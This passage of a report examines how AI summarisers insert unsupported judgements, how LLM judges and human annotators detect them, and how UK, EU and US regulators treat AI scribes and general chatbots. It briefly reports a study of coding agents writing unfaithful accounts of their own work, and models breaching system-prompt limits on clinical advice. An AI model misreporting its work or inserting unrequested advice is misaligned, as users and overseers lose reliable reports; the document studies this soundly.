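Labelling works only if the summariser can identify what it has added. In Ding and colleagues' tests, LLM judges missed most sentences that relied on outside knowledge. A summariser that also missed such sentences would put them under "Reported", and readers might then trust them more than they would in an ordinary summary. None of the experiments above tested labels of this kind, so we don't know how large that risk is.

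### Annotators and LLM judges

Measuring how often summaries contain inserted judgements requires comparing them with their sources. Human annotators usually provide the standard, but they can miss single sentences. *Averaging Bias* examined this problem in four collections where people had labelled each summary as a whole either faithful or unfaithful.

Suppose a summary has three sentences and the source supports two of them. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one 0, the summary gets the lowest score, 0, under the strict rule and counts as unfaithful. Its average score is 0.67, and an annotator might still have a good overall impression of it. The researchers had five open-weight models judge every sentence, then checked whether the human labels followed the lowest score or the average more closely. The labels followed the average more closely for all five models in two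 of the collections and for three of the five in the others.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false flag changes the lowest score to 0 but lowers the average only slightly. To check this, the researchers had an annotator label 492 sentences by hand. The judges' error rates ranged from about 10% to 29%, which the researchers calculated was too low to explain the pattern.

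They also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator reviewed a sample and found 61 of the 78 flagged sentences unfaithful. An inserted judgement is often one sentence in an otherwise accurate summary, so a label for the whole summary can miss it. A study of insertions should therefore label each sentence or claim.

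Checking summaries against their sources takes a lot of work. Ding and colleagues found that the slowest part was locating the relevant evidence in the source, so their software highlighted likely passages for the annotators. The medical experts who checked summaries and links for Kambhamettu and colleagues typically needed 10 to 25 minutes for each pair of texts, although most summaries were only about 150 words long. At that rate, checking 1,000 summaries would take about 167 to 417 hours.

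LLM judges are much cheaper than human ones, but even a small error rate per sentence adds up over a whole summary. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 41% of faithful five-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9⁵). A careless researcher could report these false flags as a high insertion rate.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested LLM judges on eight types of error planted in the work of AI agents that use electronic health records. To catch errors that the agents' final answers could hide, the judges needed to see what the record system had returned. Seeing the agents' reasoning helped little, and models specialised in medicine were not necessarily better judges.

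The choice of detector also matters. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined the reports that AI programming agents write about their own work, which are in effect summaries. The researchers' detector had an F1 score of 89% on unfaithful claims, compared with 68% for a simpler method. (F1 combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.) In one case, their detector distinguished a page that loads more items when the user presses a button from one that loads them during scrolling, while the simpler method found nothing clearly wrong.

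Validation by hand can also miss errors. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, human annotators agreed with the automatic checker on 98 of 100 verdicts, but the checker had found support for the claim in only 40 of those. A sample of 40 is too small to rule out a modest rate of missed insertions. If the checker had wrongly passed 5% of the claims it accepted, the share of unsupported claims would rise from 11% to more than 15%.

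### Insertion, detection and effect

A full measurement has three parts. The insertion rate, i, is the share of summaries that contain an inserted judgement. The detection rate, h, is the share of those insertions that readers notice. The effect, e, is how much an unnoticed insertion changes the share of readers who make a particular choice, compared with a faithful summary of the same source.

Suppose that 20% of summaries contain one inserted judgement and readers notice 30% of these. The share of summaries with an unnoticed insertion is then

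i × (1 − h) = 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%

If an unnoticed insertion raises the share of people who buy a fund by 10 percentage points, and people ignore the insertions they notice, the overall effect is 0.14 × 10, or 1.4 points.

The insertion rate depends heavily on whether researchers count claims, sentences or whole documents. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 11% of claims lacked consistent support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. Researchers studying coding agents found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 reports. In *What's Going On With Me*, 24% of the 860 sentences in GPT-4's letters for patients added medical information that wasn't in the hospital's discharge letters. GPT-4's letters had to explain a patient's condition, so many of the additions may have been welcome. Researchers should state what they count and separate helpful definitions from recommendations.

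Multiplying averages from separate studies can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that half of the insertions are blatant, and readers notice 60% of them, while the rest are so subtle that nobody notices. The average detection rate is still 30%. If an unnoticed blatant insertion shifts choices by 2 points and a subtle one by 18, the average effect is still 10. But the overall effect is now

0.10 × 0.40 × 2 + 0.10 × 1.00 × 18 = 1.88 points

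This is about a third higher than the earlier 1.4, because the insertions that influence readers most are also the ones they miss. Researchers can find such a pattern only by measuring both detection and effect for the same insertions. They should also report effects in each direction separately.

### Why false alarms matter

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of faithful summaries that readers wrongly flag. A reader who flags 30% of all summaries at random will flag about 30% of those with inserted judgements without detecting any of them.

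Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A d′ of 0 means that a reader can't tell the two kinds of summary apart. If readers flag 60% of summaries with insertions and 40% of those without, then d′ = 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5, which is poor. If they flagged only 5% of those without, d′ would be about 1.9.

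The false alarm rate matters to anyone who acts on a suspicion that a summary contains an inserted judgement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 summaries contain insertions, and readers flag 60% of those 200 and 40% of the other 800. They would flag 120 summaries with insertions and 320 without, so only 27% of their suspicions would be right, only slightly better than the 20% they would get by picking summaries at random. With a false alarm rate of 5%, 75% would be right.

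If two sources produce the same summary, any difference in how a reader responds to it is due to chance. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate, and d′ is 0. Training readers to be more suspicious would raise both rates without helping them tell the two cases apart.

Yazan and colleagues found a similar pattern for wrong answers. When people rated a question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot, their odds of answering correctly were about 2.5 times as high if the chatbot was wrong and about 0.2 times as high if it was right. That looks like general distrust, although people rated the difficulty after answering, so some ratings may reflect what they had found out. Knowledge of chatbots looked more like real skill, because people who had more of it answered better when the chatbot was wrong, with no significant difference when it was right.

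Automatic detectors can also score well by flagging too many errors. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested models on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with an error. Some models tended to flag both notes. In most of these failures, the model had found the faulty sentence in the incorrect note but still flagged the correct one. On equal numbers of correct and incorrect notes, a program that always answers "error" gets an F1 score of 67%, so F1 alone is not enough to judge a detector. The simpler detector for coding reports scored about the same, at 68%, but that doesn't mean it was guessing, since its mix of claims was different.

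### What existing studies cover

The table shows which parts of the measurement some of the main studies cover.

| Study | Insertion rate | Detection by readers | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Yes, for broader claims | No | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Yes, by sentence | No | No |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Yes, by claim | No | No |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | A small count | Partly, with the source on screen | No |
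| Yazan and colleagues | No, they set the error rate | Partly, for wrong answers | No |
| Alessa and colleagues | Partly, for changes of tone | No | Yes, for stated choices |
| Xu and colleagues | No, they chose the slant | No | Partly, for attitudes and intentions |
| Choi and colleagues | No, they chose the content | No | Yes, for real purchases |

None of these studies covers insertion, detection and the effect on decisions together. Kambhamettu and colleagues come closest on insertion and detection. They had medical residents review 34 GPT-4 summaries, and the residents found fabrications in three and extrapolations in three. But their readers answered questions about the notes and made no decisions. Alessa and colleagues measured changes in tone and readers' choices, but they tested readers only on extreme cases and did not ask whether they noticed the change.

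Cost helps to explain the gap. With the invented numbers, a researcher who gave one group ordinary summaries and another group faithful ones would be looking for a difference of 1.4 percentage points. If about half of people buy the fund anyway, a standard formula gives the number of readers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d:

n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

Detecting a difference of 1.4 points would take about 20,000 readers per group. If the researcher compared only summaries known to contain insertions with corrected versions, the expected difference would be 7 points, and about 800 readers per group would be enough. Multiplying the result by the insertion rate would give the overall effect, provided the insertions were a random sample of those the model produces rather than the most striking ones.

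Telling people to look for insertions makes them read more suspiciously than they normally would. So researchers should first ask readers for their decision, then record whether they opened the source, and only then ask which sentences the summariser added. Some readers should get faithful summaries so that researchers can count false alarms.

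## How medical regulators separate summaries from clinical advice

A growing number of doctors use ambient scribes, software that records a consultation and drafts a transcript, note or letter from it. Doctors who read the note later usually can't check it against the conversation, so they may accept a diagnosis the software added.

Medical regulators decide whether a product is a medical device, and they rarely examine individual notes. The decision matters because device makers have legal duties that other software companies don't, such as monitoring their products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

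### What a product is for

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, meaning the use indicated by its maker's claims, instructions and design. (UK and EU law call this "intended purpose".) A thermometer made for checking fevers is a medical device, but a similar one made for roasting meat isn't, even if someone uses it to check a fever.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, explains when scribes count as medical devices in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Being useful to a clinician is not enough. In the MHRA's example, software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts may help someone reach a diagnosis, but documenting a meeting is not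 in itself a medical purpose.

The FCA considers what a customer could reasonably have understood, whereas the test in device law is mostly what the maker intended. Relying on intent lets a company work out its legal position before it sells anything, and lets a regulator act before anyone gets hurt. But it works badly for inserted judgements, because a summary can contain clinical advice that the system's maker never intended.

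### How the UK's answer changed

In April 2025 NHS England, which runs England's health service, published guidance on scribes for hospitals and other care providers. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) quotes NHS England's view that products that only transcribe are "likely not medical devices", while those that use generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device". By June, according to SSLMCs, a body that represents family doctors, NHS England had announced that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class I status, the lowest class of medical device.

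The MHRA had already taken a similar position in guidance on mental health technology. Analinkumar and McCarron explain in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that the agency regarded software as a device if it summarised consultations and the summaries went into patients' records.

*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* describes a November 2025 search that found 118 AI scribes available to UK clinicians. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I medical device status.

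On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on scribes, under which summarising a clinical conversation is not in itself a medical purpose. NHS England and the MHRA told hospitals about it the same day in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). They wrote that some products are not medical devices if their makers intend them only to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes, for a clinician to review.

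The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), calls this a clarification of how the MHRA applies existing law, not a change of approach. Even so, the classification of at least one common product has changed. If Analinkumar and McCarron's account is right, an AI scribe whose summaries went into patients' records used to count as a medical device. It no longer does, provided a clinician reviews each summary before it enters the record and the maker claims nothing more for the product.

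The old rule didn't require anyone independent to check the summaries, so the change matters less than it may seem. Makers of Class I products classify them themselves, and only Class IIa and above need outside certification. But Class I makers must monitor their products in use. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report on a February 2026 meeting of companies, clinicians, regulators and researchers, points out that this duty doesn't apply to products that aren't devices. Suppliers to the health service in England must still meet a separate clinical safety standard, whether or not their product is a device.

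### Function and claims

The MHRA illustrates its position with nine examples. These five show most clearly where it draws the line.

| Example | What the product does | What its maker says | Device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | It helps with paperwork | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for terms that someone said aloud | It helps with paperwork | No |
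| 6 | Summarises, and offers "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | It only summarises, though the sales material promotes the insights | Yes |
| 7 | The same as Example 2 | It "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | It suggests diagnoses for a clinician to review | Yes |

Either a medical claim or a feature designed for a medical purpose is enough to make a product a device. Examples 2 and 7 have identical functions, and Example 7 is a device only because of its maker's claims. In Example 6 the maker says, much as in Example 2, that its product only summarises, but the product is a device because the maker designed and promoted a feature that suggests diagnoses. The MHRA doesn't accept a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the maker states or implies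 medical claims elsewhere.

Under this rule, the products in Examples 2 and 7 could write the same note about the same patient, with the same mistake, but only one maker would have to monitor for such mistakes. The best defence of the rule is that a maker's claims about a product affect how people use it. A doctor who has heard that software guides diagnosis will probably rely on it more than one who thinks it only types up notes.

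Example 4 concerns clinical codes, the standard labels for conditions and treatments in health records. The software can suggest the code for a condition that someone named, but it doesn't deduce codes from "implicit information". A product that suggested the code for diabetes only because a patient mentioned high blood-sugar readings would fall outside this example.

That is close to what Ding and colleagues call explicit support. Example 2 has a similar limit, since its maker does not intend the summary to provide information "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". The MHRA in effect uses faithfulness to describe a plain summariser, but it applies the standard to the maker's intentions rather than to the text the product writes.

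In Example 9, the product gives little or no reasoning for its suggested diagnoses, so the clinician has to rely on the result. The MHRA would also put some scribes in Class IIa, such as one whose maker intends it to estimate a patient's probability of having a disease as a basis for treatment decisions.

Delegates at the February workshop thought that an output's wording mattered too. In their view, "You may have this disease" left the decision to the user, while "You have this disease" worked as medical advice if it was new information. They also found it unclear whether telling someone that they are anaemic, and not just low in iron, counts as a diagnosis. A summariser could easily cross either line without introducing a new topic. Changing "may have" to "have" is the kind of increase in certainty that Belem and colleagues found in models' versions of academic abstracts. (The workshop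 report doesn't represent MHRA policy.)

### Outputs that nobody intended

The MHRA accepts that generative products sometimes go beyond their intended use, with or without prompting, for example by hallucinating. It says "user misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". A scribe that occasionally records a diagnosis nobody mentioned can therefore remain in the same category as Example 2.

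A stricter rule might turn every AI scribe into a medical device, and perhaps every word processor with a writing assistant, because almost any large language model can produce a diagnosis. A company also couldn't know whether its product counted as one until it had counted the errors, and the answer might change whenever it updated the model.

The word "inherently" allows for some exceptions. The MHRA expects makers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings. Makers should also consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. A company that knew its scribe regularly added diagnoses, and did not fix the problem, would struggle to call those additions unintended.

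However, the MHRA doesn't say how often an accident must happen before it counts as part of what the product does. One added diagnosis in 10,000 notes seems like a fault, but one in 20 looks more like a feature, at least to the doctors who receive the notes. A threshold would be useful because companies can measure how often their products add diagnoses by comparing notes with recordings.

The workshop delegates felt that a product's status should ultimately depend on what it does and the risks it poses, and that its maker's stated intent was not enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described a related difficulty in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). It observed that uncertainty about what a generative device might produce can make it hard to confirm the limits of its intended use.

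Users can also accidentally take a scribe beyond its purpose. Many scribes accept written instructions, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that these may lead to prompts for action or feedback on a practitioner's performance. A user who types "Summarise this consultation and list anything I forgot to ask" may not notice that the second half calls for clinical judgement. NHS England wants suppliers to have safeguards against such requests, especially if their product isn't registered as a device.

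The rule on unintended outputs also gives makers an incentive not to look for them. Evidence that a scribe often adds diagnoses could help show that it does more than its maker claims. But if the scribe isn't a device, device law doesn't require the maker to collect that evidence.

### The EU's rules

EU law also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Under MDCG 2019-11, the EU's guidance on medical software, a program's status as a medical device depends on whether it does more with data than store, archive, transmit or run simple searches on it, and whether it does so for a medical purpose that benefits individual patients. Generating a summary goes well beyond storage, so a summariser's status again depends largely on its purpose.

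The EU is stricter than Great Britain about software that qualifies as a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in Class IIa or higher, so its maker needs outside certification. In Great Britain, a scribe that qualifies as a device can generally stay in Class I unless it allows "direct diagnosis", which includes supplying decisive information for a diagnosis. EU rules apply in Northern Ireland, so a company that sells the same scribe throughout the UK has to consider both systems.

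### The exemption in US law

In December 2016 the US Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
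3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current interpretation of the statute is in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had complained that the 2022 version imposed conditions beyond those in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made the January changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

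A plain summariser is not regulated in Britain because its maker doesn't intend it to make recommendations, whereas the US exemption covers software that does make recommendations, as long as a professional can check them. The FDA's examples of functions that meet the exemption's third criterion include producing patient summaries, such as discharge papers. In one example, software gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up steps to help a clinician prepare discharge papers after an operation.

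A single specific diagnosis doesn't meet the third criterion, because the FDA interprets it as covering options, not directives. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules. Its example is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, for a health professional to review, revise and finalise. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the FDA would still regulate such a tool if it analysed the image itself, which fails the first criterion, or if it based its diagnosis on sources that nobody could verify, which fails the second.

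This radiology tool closely resembles the MHRA's Example 9, which is a device in Britain. Part of the difference is that the product in Example 9 shows little of its reasoning, so it would probably fail the FDA's fourth criterion as well. But that doesn't explain Example 6, a scribe with "insights" that the MHRA treats as a device without saying that its reasoning is hidden.

The fourth criterion works best when a recommendation is easy to recognize as one. The FDA wants makers to describe their data and methods in plain language, and to tell the clinician about missing or unexpected information for the individual patient. A doctor who sees "Consider pneumonia" can then ask what the suggestion is based on. But if the software adds a symptom to the patient's history, it looks like a fact, and the doctor has no reason to ask about it.

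The FDA recognises automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. It says this can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the system didn't prompt them. A summary could cause either error, by adding a diagnosis or leaving out an allergy.

Congress separately excluded some software for administrative support, keeping records and displaying data. A scribe that only transcribes might fit one of those categories. It is less clear whether one that generates summaries does, because it does more than display data.

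### One added word

Goodman, Yi and Morgan raised this problem two years before the FDA's revision, in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* (2024), a viewpoint article in the medical journal *JAMA*. In their main example, described in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024), a radiography report mentioned chills and a cough, and a model's summary added the word "fever".

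Doctors use illness scripts, which are mental outlines of how particular diseases usually present. Many conditions cause a cough and chills, but adding a fever may complete the script for an infection such as pneumonia. A summary that adds a fever the patient didn't report could therefore change both the diagnosis and the treatment. The mistake is easy to make because people with chills often have a fever. Ferracane and colleagues found this kind of circumstantial inference in summaries of conversations.

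Goodman and colleagues argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance gave companies an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding regulation. Even sophisticated summarisers would not clearly count as devices, because they produce general language rather than specific predictions or numerical estimates of disease. Yet two summaries of the same record might differ in length, organisation and tone, and each of these could nudge a clinician's interpretation.

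The 2026 revision strengthens the case for concern about summaries that influence a diagnosis without stating one, because the FDA now says it won't enforce device rules even against some summaries that do state one. A stated diagnosis is arguably less dangerous, however, because a doctor can see it and disagree with it.

The added word "fever" would probably fall outside both regulators' rules, because the MHRA would treat it as an unintended output and the FDA would not treat it as a recommendation. Goodman and colleagues worried that such an addition could change a diagnosis, but neither agency's test measures how much it might. One example shows that this kind of error can happen, but not how often.

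EHRIntelligence reports that researchers called for standards that go beyond accuracy and include tests for small but clinically important errors and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The researchers also recommended clinical trials of summarisers before widespread use, and clearer FDA rules for models that accept open-ended prompts.

### Unsupported diagnoses in practice

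*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports results from Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from clinical notes that language models had written under 18 experimental set-ups. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management.

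If errors are independent, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853²⁰) and a 12% chance of containing a serious one. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower the share of affected notes. The 18 set-ups were experiments, so their average doesn't describe any particular product.

An overall hallucination rate doesn't distinguish an added diagnosis from a wrong date. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, sorts 19 hallucinations by type. Twelve were mostly out-of-date information presented as current, and six were fabrications, including diagnoses that the software derived from symptoms without support in the record. Five of the six fabrications were major errors, compared with five of the 12 involving old information. The numbers are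 small, but they suggest that added diagnoses are less common than outdated facts and more likely to matter.

Summaries may also add an unsupported reason for a decision. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated family doctors' records. One AI summary mentioned a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show how well the treatment was working. The reason in the summary was a guess, like the claim that people left the knee trial because the exercises hurt. A doctor who believed the diabetes was getting worse might increase the treatment again.

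In the same study, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies or other errors in the AI summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians, so errors should not be blamed only on the software. They also gave the AI summary the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases.

Some summaries go to patients, who are less able than clinicians to spot a medical error. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes software that rewrites heart scan reports in everyday language. Clinicians gave the rewritten reports high scores, but one included an incorrect inference that a patient had received pacemaker treatment. In the United States, the audience also affects whether software meets the definition of a device, because the FDA's exemption covers recommendations to health professionals but not the same recommendations to patients.

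### What reviewing clinicians catch

Both regulators depend heavily on a clinician reading the draft. In the MHRA's examples of products that aren't medical devices, a clinician reviews the draft, and NHS England tells hospitals that users remain responsible for checking and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it.

*Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes AI-Generated Hospital Course*, a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, tested such an arrangement with real patients. Each night from August to October 2025, a system based on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays from doctors' notes and emailed them to the doctors on one ward. The system resembles the MHRA's Example 5, a tool that drafts discharge summaries from patients' records and that the MHRA does not class as a medical device.

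The doctors used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges and gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They thought 88 of the unedited summaries had no potential for harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. The doctors' burnout scores also fell during the study.

These results are encouraging but probably too favourable. Doctors used the summaries in 57% of discharges, but 88% of the feedback was about summaries they had used. If doctors tended to reject the worst drafts, the feedback would miss many of the errors. Two hallucinations in 100 summaries are also compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%. Most importantly, the study counted only the errors that busy doctors noticed. In the *Traceable Text* experiment, readers with the source on screen still answered most questions about errors wrongly, so the doctors may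 have missed some insertions too.

The amount of editing does not show how many errors reviewers caught. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians, yet the AI summaries contained more fabricated material. A long-winded paragraph may need many edits even if it is harmless, whereas deleting a false mention of "fever" from a 300-word summary changes only 0.3% of the words.

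Omissions may be the more common problem. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, found that 6.8% of AI summaries scored poorly for completeness. It attributes the low scores to omissions, not fabrications, and reports no particular cause for concern about hallucinations. But leaving out an abnormal test result can reassure the next doctor as effectively as adding the words "no concerns". The MHRA's test does little to address this because it covers information the maker intends to add, not information the product leaves out.

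Clinicians may also review notes less carefully as the software improves. The workshop delegates discussed a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians find that a scribe is usually accurate and gradually stop checking its notes. The remaining errors would then be more likely to reach patients' records. Even if clinicians caught nine out of ten notes with a serious hallucination, they would miss about 12 in every 1,000 notes, based on the 12% estimate from Asgari and colleagues' figures.

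Few researchers check more than a small share of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. Reports from ordinary use add little evidence. According to Patient Safety Learning, the magazine *HSJ* found that the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and devices, received only five about scribes and similar products in 12 months. Experts told *HSJ* that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. An inserted diagnosis is especially unlikely to be reported because someone has to notice it first.

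The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, announced an inquiry on 6 August 2026, eight days after the MHRA published its guidance. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* introduces the inquiry. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reports that HSSIB had heard hospitals were adopting scribes quickly while the safety implications "are not fully understood". HSSIB also doubted that the health service's ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents were mature enough.

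HSSIB will examine how scribes have harmed or could harm patients in adult hospital care, and who is accountable for their safety. Mills & Reeve expect it to concentrate on products that aren't medical devices, so device law doesn't require their makers to monitor them. HSSIB plans to publish its report in summer 2027, and hospitals will probably have signed many of their scribe contracts by then.

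## General-purpose systems without a single intended use

Rules based on intended use depend on a stated use. The maker of an ambient scribe can state one in a sentence, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can't, because people give the same chatbot blood tests, pension letters and leases. A company that offers help with almost anything has arguably intended all of these uses or none in particular.

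One result is a gap in device law. The systematic review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* notes that people use language models in medicine even when the rules don't cover them. Makers of general-purpose models advise against using them for clinical decisions, but according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

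Adapting a general model to one medical task doesn't fully solve the problem. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to define, estimate, reduce and monitor a product's risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this approach conflicts with the general capabilities the adapted model retains. A product's risks are hard to list when it can also do many other things.

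### From a summary to a decision

Someone can move from one use to another without noticing, as in this invented conversation. A 59-year-old gets a letter from a former employer's pension scheme offering £8,400 a year from age 65 or £6,300 a year from 60, with a decision due by 31 March. They paste the letter into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The chatbot gives only the amounts, the ages and the deadline.

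The reader then asks whether the reduction is large. The chatbot replies that losing a quarter of a pension for life is "a steep price" for five extra years of payments. The fraction is right, but the early pension pays £31,500 before the later one starts. The later pension pays £2,100 a year more, so if we ignore tax, inflation and interest, it takes 15 years to catch up, by which time the reader is 80. The chatbot could equally have called the early pension a good deal for anyone who doesn't expect to live that long.

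Next, the reader mentions a heart condition and asks whether it matters. The chatbot replies that people in poor health often take their pensions early. Finally, the reader asks, "So what should I do?" The chatbot recommends taking the pension at 60 and writing to the scheme before the deadline.

The four features of advice appear at different points:

| Feature | First present | Reason |
|---|---|---|
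| It concerns the listener's own situation | First reply | The letter is about the reader's own pension. |
| The listener can reasonably take it as guidance | Second reply | "A steep price" is a verdict on one of the two options. |
| The speaker says what to do | Third reply by implication, fourth outright | The remark about poor health favours one option. |
| The speaker intends to guide the listener | Third reply, as an outside observer would see it | The chatbot chose the remark to fit the reader's health. |

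With a personal letter, then, one feature is present before the chatbot adds anything. The second reply already works as guidance, although the reader asked only about the size of a number. Its phrase "a steep price" counts against the option that the chatbot recommends in its fourth reply, so a reader who stopped after two replies would have left with the opposite advice.

Researchers who sort conversations by how they begin may miss this kind of drift. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) uses a classifier to identify users whose first message seeks help with a real personal decision. The classifier's instructions treat a request to compare named alternatives as advice-seeking and a request to summarise as a task. The classifier would probably exclude the pension conversation, even though it ends with a recommendation that could affect someone for the rest of their life.

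### Chatbots with instructions not to advise

A company could try to keep its chatbot within regulatory limits by telling it what they are. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation as a device. They also told it that it could support but not replace or direct a professional's judgement, and that it would break the rules if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

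Each model then received three requests in turn. The first was about preventive care, the second described an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and the third came from a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran each of five clinical settings five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each request. The table shows the share of responses that contained the device-like output the instructions had ruled out.

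| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

In four answers about preventive care, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. The zero in the table is based only on the final text.

The instructions clearly didn't work in emergencies. But Weissman and colleagues also judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, and some were steps any bystander should take, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions and withheld this advice would have been less useful. Models also have the most reason to be direct in emergencies, so we can infer little from these figures about how they would handle a pension letter. The models date from May 2024, and the FDA has since relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation,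 so it might treat some of these answers differently now.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested how often 41 models qualify their advice about mental health treatment. It presented the same cases as if they came from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. Of the 35,055 open-ended responses, 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations.

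The answers depended on who seemed to be asking. Models suggested consulting a professional in 95% of responses to patients and caregivers and 66% of responses to clinicians. The disclaimer appeared in 14% and 6%, respectively. This difference is reasonable up to a point, since clinicians are already professionals. But models usually can't check who the user is, so a patient who writes in a doctor's vocabulary may get fewer warnings.

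Both studies used requests for advice. No study seems to have tested how often current models add a recommendation when someone asks only for a summary of a personal letter. Peters and Chin-Yee's rate of 1.5–3% comes closest, but it concerns older models and research abstracts, which aren't addressed to anyone in particular. Testing this would be fairly easy. Researchers could collect letters that contain no recommendations, ask models to summarize each one with and without a sentence about the user's circumstances, and count the recommendations in the summaries.

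They should count referrals separately. "Talk to your doctor about this" is a recommendation, and if it isn't in the letter, the summariser inserted it. If models add referrals to summaries nearly as often as they did in *Curbside Chatbots*, referrals would far outnumber all the other recommendations in the count. Most would be harmless, but a referral can alarm someone whose letter said everything was normal.

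### What providers tell their users

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as updated in October 2025, prohibit using its products to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The betting platform Kalshi then claimed in a post that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice. According to TechYes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, called this untrue, saying that the restriction was not new and that ChatGPT would still help people "understand legal and health information".

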